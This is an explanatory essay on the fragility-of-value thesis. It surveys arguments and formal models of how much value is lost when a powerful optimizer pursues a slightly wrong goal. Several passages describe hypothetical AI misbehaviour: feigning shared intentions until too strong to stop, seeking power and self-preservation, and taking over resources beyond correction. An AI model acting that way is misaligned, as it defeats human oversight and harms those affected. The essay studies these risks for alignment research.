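# The fragility of human values and how far it depends on optimization power

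## What the fragility thesis says and what optimization power means

According to the fragility thesis, if a powerful agent shaped the future by values that almost matched human values but missed some detail, that future would be worth almost nothing to people. The agent is usually taken to be an artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, named the idea in *Value is Fragile* (2009). It now underlies much of the case for thinking that advanced AI could be dangerous even in the hands of well-meaning designers, because nobody knows how to write down exactly what people value.

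The fragility thesis depends on both a claim about values and an assumption about how much power is behind a faulty goal and whether anyone can still correct it. The original essay leaves this assumption mostly implicit. The assumption is necessary because many things pursue slightly wrong goals without ruining anything. For example, a thermostat that reads two degrees too warm keeps the house chilly only until somebody turns the dial.

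### The original claim and the later one

Yudkowsky claimed that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" if it is "not shaped by a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals", or from what he called metamorals, roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. He would be happy with a galaxy of incomprehensible beings who trade incomprehensible goods, and he thought a good outcome would look something like that. But he did not think it would arise by itself. Valuable things appear because some agent that values them acts to produce them, and an agent with other goals has no reason to. His usual example is the paperclip maximizer. A maximizer is a system that always takes the option that ranks highest under its goal, and this one ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them.

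In the essay, Yudkowsky claimed only that some kinds of error are fatal. "Not every single blow will shatter all value," he wrote, though more than one could, and he gave examples such as a mind that lacks the human distaste for repetition. Seven years later, Yudkowsky (2016) made a stronger claim in *Complexity of value*. He imagined an AI that has only 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte exact description of worthwhile happiness. It might produce 0% of the possible value rather than 95%, and he expected value to fall off rapidly as the description mutates. This claim is about typical errors, so a few well-chosen examples cannot establish it. The earlier essay does not try to argue the matter in full either, and Yudkowsky said that a proper defence would draw on about 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias.

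In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) summed up the lesson that readers easily take from Yudkowsky: "extreme optimization for a slightly-wrong utility function" tends to lead to worthless or horrible outcomes. (A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better.) Yudkowsky's original thesis covers futures that nobody steers as well as futures steered by the wrong values. Carlsmith's later version applies only where something optimizes hard for a wrong target. It is narrower but also easier to examine, since optimization can be stronger or weaker.

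### Complexity, orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Yudkowsky's 2016 article treats fragility as one of several propositions that support a broader thesis, the complexity of value, so the two are easy to confuse. Complexity means that human values have no short description, because they do not reduce to one principle. An AI that had to do the right thing without further human advice would therefore need a great deal of information about what the right thing is. Yudkowsky points to the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a couple of dozen more. Some of these might be explained as means to others, but an agent that valued them only as means could drop them for something more efficient. An agent that cared only about happiness might grant people a little freedom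 where that cheered them up, but if it were powerful, it would end up creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom.

Fragility concerns how much value is lost when a small piece of the description is missing. *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this debate, compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not reach a person 90% similar to your friend. Fragility is separate from complexity, since a phone number is fragile even though it is very simple. A photograph may run to several million bytes and still look fine with a few thousand wrong pixels. Human values could likewise require a long description without being fragile.

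In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. If he is right, nobody can count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to notice that its goal is silly and drop it. But the thesis does not settle how bad the outcome would be if an AI's goals were slightly wrong. Someone could accept that paperclip maximizers are possible and still expect an AI with almost human goals to build a good world. The fragility thesis does depend on orthogonality in one respect. If intelligence by itself corrected defective goals, slight errors would disappear as systems became smarter, and the harm they might have done would hardly matter.

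In the same paper, Bostrom set out instrumental convergence. He expected many different agents to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with nearly any final goal. Survival is one, since an agent that still exists can keep working toward its goal. Keeping its present goal is another, since that makes the agent more likely to fulfil it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalizes the idea. It scores a situation by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals, and staying alive with options open scores higher than being dead. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) qualifies this kind of result by showing that many pairs of situations cannot be ranked by any of the four power relations it examines, which limits how well those relations predict the behaviour of an agent with unknown goals.

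An agent would find time and money useful even if it had flawless human values. The fragility thesis is about how much the world would be worth after an agent with slightly wrong values had reshaped it to fit them.

### Goodhart's law and the size of an error

Goodhart's law is the nearest thing to a mechanism for fragility. It says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes it. The measure is a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what people care about, which is called true value here. A school that pays its teachers for exam results will get better exam results and may get less learning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws on earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to describe several ways this happens. Choosing the highest score favours options whose scores were inflated by measurement error. It can also lead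 into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and true value no longer holds. Intervening on a situation may change the relationship itself, and other people may learn to game the measure. Carlsmith considers an argument for fragility based on the breakdown in new conditions, known as extremal Goodhart. True value and proxy may be correlated among familiar options, but extreme optimization searches harder over a much larger space, where the correlation may fail. The option with the top proxy score is then no better, by true value, than one drawn at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to anyone. Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, since somebody still has to explain when and why the correlation fails.

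Much also depends on what "slightly" means. Suppose the proxy's score differs from true value by at most ε for every option the system could take. Sienicki and Sienicki show that even a perfect maximizer of the proxy then loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best option. The proxy can underrate the best option by at most ε and overrate the system's choice by at most ε, and the system's choice scores at least as high on the proxy as the best option does. So if the two scores stay within one point of each other on a hundred-point scale, even a perfect maximizer loses at most two points.

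Errors that are small in this sense are harmless at any level of power, insofar as the scores capture what matters, so the fragility thesis must concern errors that are small in another sense. For example, the missing 50 bytes are a small share of a description, and a proxy's error may look small because the proxy agrees with true value on every case anyone has tested. In both cases the error may be enormous for some option nobody has looked at, and a strong enough search may find that option. Whether real errors are like this is an empirical question.

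### Two measures of optimization power

"Extreme" needs a scale. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one that needs only a list of possible outcomes and the order in which the system prefers them. Find the outcome that actually came about. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high, that one included, and divide by the total. The smaller this share, the narrower the target the system has hit. A logarithm turns the share into bits:

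$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2(\text{share of outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved})$$

A system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes has hit a target of two in eight, which is 2 bits of optimization power. A target of one in 1,024 is 10 bits, and each additional bit halves the target. When there are infinitely many outcomes, or some are more likely than others, the measure replaces the count with the probability that a result at least as good would have occurred if the system had done nothing.

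*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) examines this definition and some alternatives, and finds none of them satisfactory. Bits depend only on the order of outcomes, so the second best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Measures that include the size of the differences have other problems. One of them gives a different result if a terrible but impossible outcome is added to the list. Another difficulty is how to account for what would have happened by default. A commenter on the post observed that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the score may depend as much on the surroundings as on the agent.

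Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, take a different approach, in which power is a setting that one can turn up. Their leading example is the Boltzmann form:

$$\Pr(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x before the system acts, g(x) is the score that the system's goal gives to x, and k is the system's power. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As k rises, probability moves from low-scoring outcomes to high-scoring ones. If three outcomes start out equally likely and have scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, the best one has a probability of about 51% at k = 1 and more than 99% at k = 10. As k grows without limit, only the top-scoring outcomes keep any probability, and the system becomes a maximizer.

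The Boltzmann form is one member of a wider class. Cross and colleagues define an optimizer as any rule under which zero power leaves the probabilities unchanged, more power never lowers the expected score, and unlimited power concentrates the probability near the top score. Their theorems about catastrophic goals cover the whole class.

The two measures differ at high power. With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, a system can reach at most 10 bits, because no target is narrower than a single outcome, but k can increase without limit. The value of k is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling k. Bits are the better measure of what a system has achieved, while k is more convenient for studying what happens to true value as a system with a fixed, faulty goal grows stronger.

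### Search strength and reach

An early reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits of optimization in an arbitrary domain. Fifteen years later, a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised the same worry with an example of two buttons, one that brings about your ideal world and one that gets you a taco. Someone who presses the first button scores a vast number of bits just for moving a finger.

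The term "optimization power" conflates search strength with reach. Search strength is how thoroughly a system searches its available options for the one its goal ranks highest. Reach is the range of outcomes it can bring about. A chess engine has great search strength and very little reach. It may examine millions of positions before it moves, but all it can do is move a piece. A careless government has the opposite combination. It may adopt the first farm policy a minister suggests, without comparing it to anything, and change how a whole country eats.

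In the Boltzmann form, k represents search strength, and the starting probabilities p determine which outcomes the system can reach. An outcome with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however large k becomes. Cross and colleagues assume that every state of the world in their model has some probability at the start, so their system can already steer toward any state, and only its search gets stronger. A chess engine can affect only the chessboard, so a theorem about unlimited k in such a model applies to it only if the model's world contains nothing else.

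Sienicki and Sienicki list autonomy, access to resources, delegated authority and coordination with others as sources of a real system's reach, but they offer no formula for combining these with cognitive ability. A model that only writes text has few direct means of action, though it can also have effects through people who act on the text. A much less capable system can matter more if it runs in thousands of places or has a critical role. Reach can also change. Operators may expand a system's role, and a system that searches well may find ways to expand its role itself. Instrumental convergence is in effect the claim that many such systems would have reason to do so.

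A chess engine searches well but has little reach, so if its goal is slightly wrong and it overvalues bishops, it only loses some games. The careless government has wide reach and can do enormous harm with a slightly wrong goal, but it does not search every possible policy for the one where its proxy differs most from true value, and its successors may repeal what it did. The fragility thesis is most plausible for a system that has both strong search and wide reach, and whose actions nobody can reverse.

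That last condition concerns outside correction, meaning the changes that people, institutions or other systems make to a system, or to its effects, after an error shows. Outside correction also comes in degrees. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to its source, have the authority to act and be able to interrupt the system while essential services keep running. A hospital or bank that depends on a system may have the legal right to switch it off but no workable way to do without it. Stopping the source of the problem also does not undo harm that has already spread.

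If a system's goal departs slightly from true value, whether that error would destroy nearly all value therefore depends on the kind of error, the strength and reach of the system's search, and how much outside correction there is.

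## Thought experiments about leaving out one human value

In 2009, Yudkowsky supported the fragility thesis largely by imagining minds that each have nearly all of human values but lack one thing. He left readers to judge whether they would want the future such a mind would make.

### Three minds with one value missing

The best-known case in *Value is Fragile* concerns boredom, meaning the human wish not to do the same thing over and over. It describes a mind that has every human value except this one. The mind works out which experience is best and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. No single replay is bad, but someone who would gladly have the experience once may see little point in a universe that contains nothing else.

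The second mind wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky calls it its own experience machine, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives users any experience they like. In the third case, the converse, an agent cares about everything humans value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not quite know whether such an agent is possible.

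Even an agent that does not value novelty has to explore when it does not yet know its best option, like a newcomer trying the restaurants in a town. Yudkowsky accepts this, but his companion essay *In Praise of Boredom* distinguishes exploration as a means from the human taste for a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake. An ideal optimizer would try new restaurants only as long as the information was worth the risk of a bad dinner, and then eat at the same place forever. One commenter objected that new information and an accurate picture of the world remain useful to almost any agent, so something like boredom and something like a concern for real objects would return as means to other ends. This commenter thought that even a paperclip maximizer might well produce more human value than all of history so far, though much less than a friendly AI would.

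Variety alone would not make a future good either. Carlsmith points out that the digits of pi and constantly changing static never settle into a repeating pattern, but few people would want a universe full of them.

*Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, later restated the boredom case with a milder error. It describes an alien species that shares almost all human values but is much less prone to boredom. The species "might" devote most of its computing power to repeating one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours each time. The same page applies the phone-number analogy to a goal system that is 90% right.

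The phone number analogy explains what the thesis means but gives little reason to believe it. Phone companies assign numbers without regard to who resembles whom, so two similar numbers may belong to very different people. But if you get the last digit of a house number wrong, you end up a few doors away, probably outside a similar house. The thesis therefore needs a separate argument that values are more like phone numbers than house numbers. The analogy also has nothing that corresponds to optimization power, because the effort put into dialing doesn't affect who answers.

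MIRI thought some small differences would not be fatal. Suppose two rival projects each build an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better, instead of giving it a list of good ideas. The project whose researchers are 20% kinder might then do about as well as the other, because both AIs would arrive at much the same values. On this view, building a friendly AI is more like passing a threshold than improving by 10% at a time.

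### Goals that leave out much more

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a literal goal in a way the programmers did not foresee and would hate. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes the main example, in which programmers tell a superintelligent AI to make people smile, expecting it to use jokes. The AI instead paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile, which is more efficient. If the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres.

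In Bostrom's example, the AI may know exactly what its programmers meant, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what they meant. This knowledge mainly helps it pretend to share their intentions until it is too strong to stop.

The goal "make people smile" leaves out nearly all human values, so its failure is weak evidence about a goal that leaves out only one. The example is better evidence about patching a goal with prohibitions. Each prohibition removes one bad option, and a strong search then finds another that may be just as bad.

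Even a paperclip is hard to specify. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that would snap if anyone used them. If a paperclip must have a reasonable chance of being useful, there must be people with paper to clip, and the AI making the paperclips becomes considerably less threatening. A small change in a definition can therefore make the outcome much better as well as much worse.

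Petersen also questions whether programmers could give an AI a finished goal. He argues that they could never fill in all the details in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn its final goal, and that learning a goal amounts to reasoning about it. He thinks ethics could enter through that reasoning. He grants that it is highly controversial whether coherent reasoning alone makes an agent ethical, and mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering. His argument therefore relies on further beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to have. If he is right, an intelligent mind might not keep the defective goal that Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagine.

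Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the most general point in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A system that optimizes a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

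Maximizing some values can eliminate one that was left out, because they compete for the same resources. Suppose an AI divides 100 hectares between wheat and woodland, and the owner values the result at the square root of the product of the two areas. The best division is 50 hectares each, which gives a value of 50. An AI that maximizes only wheat plants it on all 100 hectares, and the value falls to zero. Its objective doesn't penalize woodland, but woodland takes up land that could grow wheat.

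If the AI's goal includes woodland but gives it too little weight, the AI might plant 70 hectares of wheat and leave 30 of woodland. The owner would then get about 46, or 92% of the best possible value. With 90 hectares of wheat, the share falls to 60%, and with 99 it falls to about 20%. In this example, underweighting something is much less harmful than leaving it out, unless the weight is tiny. The alien species with a low boredom setting is more like the farm with 90 or 99 hectares of wheat than the one with 100, so how much value is lost depends heavily on how low "much lower" is.

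That result depends on the form of the goal. If the AI gives 0.6 points for each hectare of wheat and 0.4 for each hectare of woodland, and adds them up, it clears all the woodland even though woodland is in its goal. Russell wrote "often", though, and some omitted variables do not change. The AI has no reason to repaint the barn if the colour does not affect the harvest. Omitted variables are at risk when they compete with the goal for land, time or energy. By Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence, a very powerful system would find a use for most of those resources.

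### What the cases assume besides the error

The bad outcomes also depend on four conditions: the system is a maximizer, it controls all the resources, nobody corrects it later, and its goal always favours having more. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell state some of these conditions and leave others implicit.

| Case | Maximizer | Control of all resources | No later correction | Always wants more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
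| No boredom | Replays the single best experience | As far as it can ever reach | Until the end of time | Another replay always counts |
| Feelings without their objects | Pursues the feelings people most enjoy | Implied: the whole future turns dull | Implied | Implied |
| No conscious experience | The agent is an "optimizer" | The universe has no witnesses | Implied | Implied |
| Smiles and happiness | Takes the most efficient route | Decisive advantage over all other intelligences | Hides its aim until it is too strong to stop | Permanent smiles or bliss |
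| Omitted variables | Optimizes its objective | Only the variables it can set | Russell adds that the effects can be irreversible | No amount is specified as enough |

Yudkowsky argued separately for two of the conditions, control of resources and lack of correction. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he set out the view that an AI able to improve itself could gain ability very fast by human standards. People would then be unlikely to restrain it in the long run, and the preferences of the first such AI could mostly determine what becomes of life from Earth. Anyone who accepts this view has a reason to grant both conditions, but that reason comes from a theory about the growth of AI, and the thought experiments add no support to it.

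The failures Bostrom describes also require an unusually capable system. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on his book, noted in *Superintelligence 12* that such failures leave no chance to try again and that they require a great deal of success in building a competent agent. In many other failures, the AI does not do much.

Suppose the mind without boredom accepts any experience that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. It then need not fill the universe with copies of a single experience, but it still has no reason to seek variety and might repeat itself.

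Bostrom doubts that a "good enough" goal would be safe. An AI told to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it keeps making more, or builds a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it might have failed. That AI is still a maximizer, because it maximizes the probability of having made a million paperclips instead of the number of paperclips. A different design stops once it is 95% sure. Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees it would get to 95% in a way that people find natural. He may be right, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that disaster is very likely. Danaher, in his account for the IEET, wrote that he did not know what to make of these possibilities.

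A mind without boredom that controls only one data centre can fill only that data centre with replays. The rest of the world stays as varied as before, so the loss is limited to what the data centre could have provided, plus any damage the mind does elsewhere. Limited power changes the smile case even more. An AI that can only send text cannot paralyse anybody, so telling jokes may be its best way to make people smile. Its goal is still just as wrong, but the available option that best serves that goal is roughly what the programmers wanted. It might still seek more options, and Carlsmith treats its incentive to take over the world as a separate matter.

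If people can still switch the AI off, they would presumably do so after seeing the first few frozen faces. But this depends largely on whether they can see the error. An observer would soon notice a mind replaying one experience, and could expose a mind that only feels it has made discoveries by asking to see them. An agent without conscious experience would be much harder to detect, because its discoveries are real and it may behave just as a conscious agent would. People might approve of everything it did and never find out that it had no experiences.

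An AI that pretends to share its programmers' aims could also hide the other errors, at least for a time. Danaher thinks the assumptions behind this kind of deception raise significant problems. Russell has proposed designing the machine to be uncertain about its true objective, which should make it more controllable and more deferential to people. People could then still correct an omission in its model of their values.

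Carlsmith considers an AI that gets 99% of its available utility from a very small amount of resources and needs the galaxies only for the last 1%. If the mind without boredom were like this, a small supply of replays would nearly satisfy it. It would gain much less from taking everything else, though it might still do so if that were easy. Carlsmith adds that an AI with many different wants may spend most of its resources on whichever want takes the most to satisfy. A single want that demanding could restore the problem, but this requires the further assumption that the AI has one.

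If none of the four conditions holds, Yudkowsky's cases still support his point that valuable things need an agent with a reason to produce them. But when one agent leaves something out, people lose it only if nobody else can supply it.

### Turner and Wentworth on what "fragile" means

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who worked on the formal results about power-seeking, thought that people arguing over fragility were often arguing about different propositions. He was reviewing an essay in which Grace doubted the thesis, partly because machines can draw convincing faces that nobody could specify exactly. In Turner's view, fragility is a measure of sensitivity, namely how much worse the final outcome is for people if the motives of some important actor change in a particular way. It is measured for a given starting state of the world and given dynamics, meaning how the agents and institutions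 in it behave from then on.

The measure is undefined until someone specifies both the kind of error and the dynamics. An error in training a system to learn human values differs from an error in the utility function of a finished maximizer, and the same faulty utility function has different effects in a maximizer and in a milder optimizer. Turner also imagined a society that had learned to manage the effects of machine learning before it adopted recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. He thought such a society would have given up less of its attention and kept firmer control of its future, so errors in training those systems would have mattered less.

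This explains how two people can agree about the size of an error and still disagree about whether value is fragile. One expects a maximizer to take over quickly and calls value fragile. The other expects AI to arrive as many separate services with roughly right incentives, and says it isn't. They disagree about how AI will develop. Turner would ask which errors do great damage under a given form of optimization, which arrangements withstand a given set of errors, and what people are likely to build.

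He also pointed out that Yudkowsky argues in his 2009 essay that something entangled with human values has to steer the future, but never explicitly claims that somebody will build a maximizer with a faulty goal. Turner suggested an argument for why a future that nobody steers toward what people value would contain almost nothing of worth. A world that people would find decent uses resources, and most other purposes are better served by using those resources differently. In his view, an AI that asked permission before doing anything irreversible would not refute Yudkowsky's claim, since people would still be steering the future through it.

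John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, wanted to keep the dynamics out of the definition so that people could study the concept once and apply it to many scenarios. He thought the definition lacked a measure of distance between values. Two goals may be close in human concepts but far apart in the concepts an AI has learned, or the other way round, and nobody knows how to formalize the human measure. He therefore asked under which measures human values are fragile. The scenario then determines which measure matters. If one AI suddenly takes over, the measure that matters is probably what that AI treats as similar. In a world of many AI-run companies, it might be profitability, so that two outcomes count as close if the companies earn about the same in both.

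The two came near to agreement once they wrote the problem down. Let *u* be true value, *u′* the slightly wrong version, and *W* the set of world-states that the system can reach. The system brings about *w′*, the state in *W* that *u′* ranks highest. Fragility is then a matter of how much true value this loses:

$$\text{loss} = \max_{w \in W} u(w) - u(w')$$

Wentworth offered a toy model of when the loss is small. Start at the best state, *w\**, and look at small moves away from it. If the best state is a smooth peak, value is level there to begin with, and how fast it falls depends on how sharply it curves in each direction:

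$$u(w^* + d) \approx u(w^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i c_i d_i^2$$

Here *dᵢ* is how far the world moves in direction *i*, and *cᵢ* is how much people care about that direction. The *cᵢ* are the sizes of the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose *c* is 2 for variety and 0.02 for the exact shade of the sky. A move of 3 units lowers value by 9 points for variety and by 0.09 for the shade of the sky. This is like walking on a narrow ridge, where you lose almost no height by going a long way along the top but descend quickly if you step to the side.

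If constraints allow movement only along the ridge, a wrong goal does little harm however hard the system pursues it, but even a modest error may do serious harm if the system can also move sideways. The constraints on *W* limit which states the system can reach, so specifying them brings back the dynamics that Wentworth removed from the definition.

Wentworth said the model had a very long list of problems. An obvious one is that it describes only states close to the best one, while a universe of replays is very far from anything people would choose. Turner liked the formulation but had not decided whether there were good theorems to find.

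### Paperclips and nearly right values

Carlsmith asks whether optimization has to be extreme for a wrong goal to lose nearly everything. It seems not to for paperclips, since even a mild, direct effort to make paperclips creates very little that people value, and a mild effort to promote human values involves few paperclips. But paperclips are nothing like human values, and he worries that constantly imagining AIs with such alien goals makes fragility look more plausible than it should.

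He compares this with an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of what those words mean. In ordinary situations it may behave much like an AI with the right ideas. It is far less clear how much optimization, and in what circumstances, would make the two diverge radically.

Another of Carlsmith's examples compares average utilitarianism, which tells people to maximize average well-being, with total utilitarianism, which tells them to maximize the total. If a doctor's choices do not affect how many people exist, the two theories give her the same advice however thoroughly she searches her options, because raising the total also raises the average. A ruler who could decide how many people will ever live might get opposite advice. The total view could favour a vast population with lives barely worth living, while the average view could favour a few extremely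 happy people. Carlsmith thinks that some extremity is needed to break the correlation between nearly right values and the right ones, but how much is an open question, and the answer probably differs from one pair of values to another.

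## Mathematical models of a slightly wrong goal pursued without limit

Carlsmith left open how much optimization it takes for nearly right values to diverge from the right ones. One approach is to describe a small world mathematically, give a system in it a slightly wrong goal, and work out where the system ends up if nothing limits its search. Some results guarantee that a slightly wrong goal is harmless, while others show that it can be ruinous. These results are consistent because they use different meanings of "slightly".

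### Errors that are small for every outcome

One guarantee is the 2ε bound that Sienicki and Sienicki gave for a proxy that is within ε of true value at every outcome the system can reach. With *u* for true value, *u′* for the proxy, *w\** for the best reachable outcome and *w′* for the one the system picks, the proof takes three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u(w') &\ge u'(w') - \varepsilon\\
&\ge u'(w^*) - \varepsilon\\
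&\ge u(w^*) - 2\varepsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

Stronger search therefore cannot break the bound, and making more outcomes reachable can break it only if the error exceeds ε for some of the new outcomes.

The proof also shows that a ruinous error must be in the proxy's rating of either the best outcome or the one the system picks. If a maximizer loses 90 points on a hundred-point scale, its proxy must have underrated the best outcome or overrated the chosen one by at least 45 points. People would not ordinarily call an error that large slight, unless they were averaging it over many outcomes or counting how little of the description of the goal was wrong.

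### Errors that are small on average

Developers cannot check a proxy on every outcome, so they test it on a sample and look at the average error. Suppose there are a million outcomes, and the proxy scores all of them correctly except one, which is worth 0 points but gets a score of 100. The average error is only 0.0001 points. But if no other outcome scores as high as 100, a maximizer picks the worthless one and loses all the value it could have achieved. To guarantee from the average alone that the maximizer loses no more than two points, developers would need an average error of at most 0.000002 points.

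Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved a related result for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Here the reward comes from a model trained on data. If that model's average error on test data is low enough, the resulting behaviour loses little even in the worst case. But an error that is low but above that threshold can still lead to behaviour that loses a lot, mainly because optimization changes what the system does, so it reaches situations that were rare in the data.

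Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimization drives expected true value to its lowest level, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimizer is used. Their simplest model has finitely many outcomes, each worth between 0 and 1, and developers can guarantee only that the proxy is exactly right about a certain share of them. If people value no outcome at a full 1, a guarantee that allows even one mistake also allows a catastrophic proxy. That proxy scores the worst outcome as 1 and every other outcome as people do.

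People can tolerate a less accurate proxy if many different futures would fully satisfy them. If they give several outcomes a perfect score of 1, a proxy can only raise the worst outcome to a tie with them, and an optimizer might choose any of the tied outcomes. A catastrophic proxy must therefore also underrate every perfect outcome. With 1,000 outcomes, of which 99 are perfect and the rest vary in value, it must be wrong about at least 100, or 10% of the total.

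This protection disappears in a continuous world, where the guarantee also allows small errors. Developers in this model know that the proxy is off by more than a tolerance α in less than a share β of the cases they sample. The proxy can therefore score every perfect outcome slightly too low and still meet the guarantee. Cross and colleagues proved that some catastrophic proxy always meets it, however small α and β are and whatever people value.

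The proof constructs a proxy by adding a thin spike to the true value function at its lowest point. For example, in a world with a single dimension *x*, running from 0 to 1, where true value is *x*, the proxy could be 1 at *x* = 0, fall to 0 by *x* = 0.001, and then climb steadily to 0.99 at *x* = 1. Outside the spike, the proxy is never off by more than 0.01. A tester who samples the range uniformly at random hits the spike about once in 1,000 tries and has a 37% chance of missing it 1,000 times in a row. But the proxy is highest at *x* = 0, the worst state in that world, so a maximizer chooses that state.

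With many dimensions, the spike does not have to be narrow to fill very little of the space. If it covers a tenth of the range in each of ten dimensions, it fills only one ten-billionth.

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, and they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. They call their spiked proxy "not particularly natural", and expect that if the test is strict, the most natural proxies that pass it will be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, and a function with an arbitrary spike at its worst point looks less simple than the same function without the spike. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function, and Cross and colleagues note that one can make any given function as probable or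 improbable as one likes by changing the language.

The theorem is a good argument against the claim that a strict enough test makes unlimited optimization safe, but it gives little reason to expect such a spike in an actual system.

### Goals that leave something out

Leaving something out of the goal is a more natural mistake than adding a spike, and it underlies Yudkowsky's thought experiments. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled this mistake in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world. The attributes draw on shared resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system's goal is a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world in small steps, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

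Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its goal is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the system could still move resources from an omitted attribute to one that its goal includes. Russell wrote that optimizers "often" push neglected variables to extremes, but in this model they always do, because everything people value competes for the same resources.

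One example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four amounts. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement.

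Suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18, and no attribute can go below zero. As the system raises revenue and engagement together, the total climbs to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. When diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the total is about 14.

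The designers have lost about 30% of the value they could have had. The result can be arbitrarily bad only under two further conditions. First, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Second, for any level of value, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be compact. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leaves the set, because the world becomes either infeasible or worse than that level.

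Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that compactness is necessary and sufficient for their result. If it holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of value, however low, there is a floor low enough that the system ends up at that level or below. If it fails, there is an incomplete proxy that a system can pursue to the limit while true value keeps returning to a decent level. Given some technical conditions, compactness holds, for example, when every attribute has diminishing returns that fade to nothing. In that case, more of one good thing never makes up for ruining another.

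Two towns that share a fixed water supply show how much depends on the floor. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts by which each town's supply is above or below normal, so that *x* + *y* cannot exceed zero. Suppose that each town suffers more and more sharply as its supply falls:

$$u = -(e^{-x} + e^{-y})$$

The best division is *x* = *y* = 0, which has a value of −2. A system that counts only the first town's water takes as much as it can from the second. Value falls to about −3 if the pipes let it take 1 unit, about −148 if they let it take 5, and about −22,000 if they let it take 10. The goal is equally wrong in all three cases, and only the amount of water the system can take differs.

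### Neth's objections to the compactness condition

The philosopher Sven Neth argued in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that compactness is the wrong condition. In one way it is too weak, because it does not imply that pursuing the proxy makes anything worse. In Neth's example, the two goods are happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and true value is *x* + *y*. Neither good can go below zero, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20. A system that maximizes only happiness ends up with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 units of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. As Neth notes, the lower bound limits how much beauty can be lost.

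In another way, compactness is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. With such a measure, every feasible state is at least as good as the worst level, and the feasible states extend without limit toward having less, so they don't form a compact set. But a system that neglects beauty does much the same harm whether or not value has a worst possible level.

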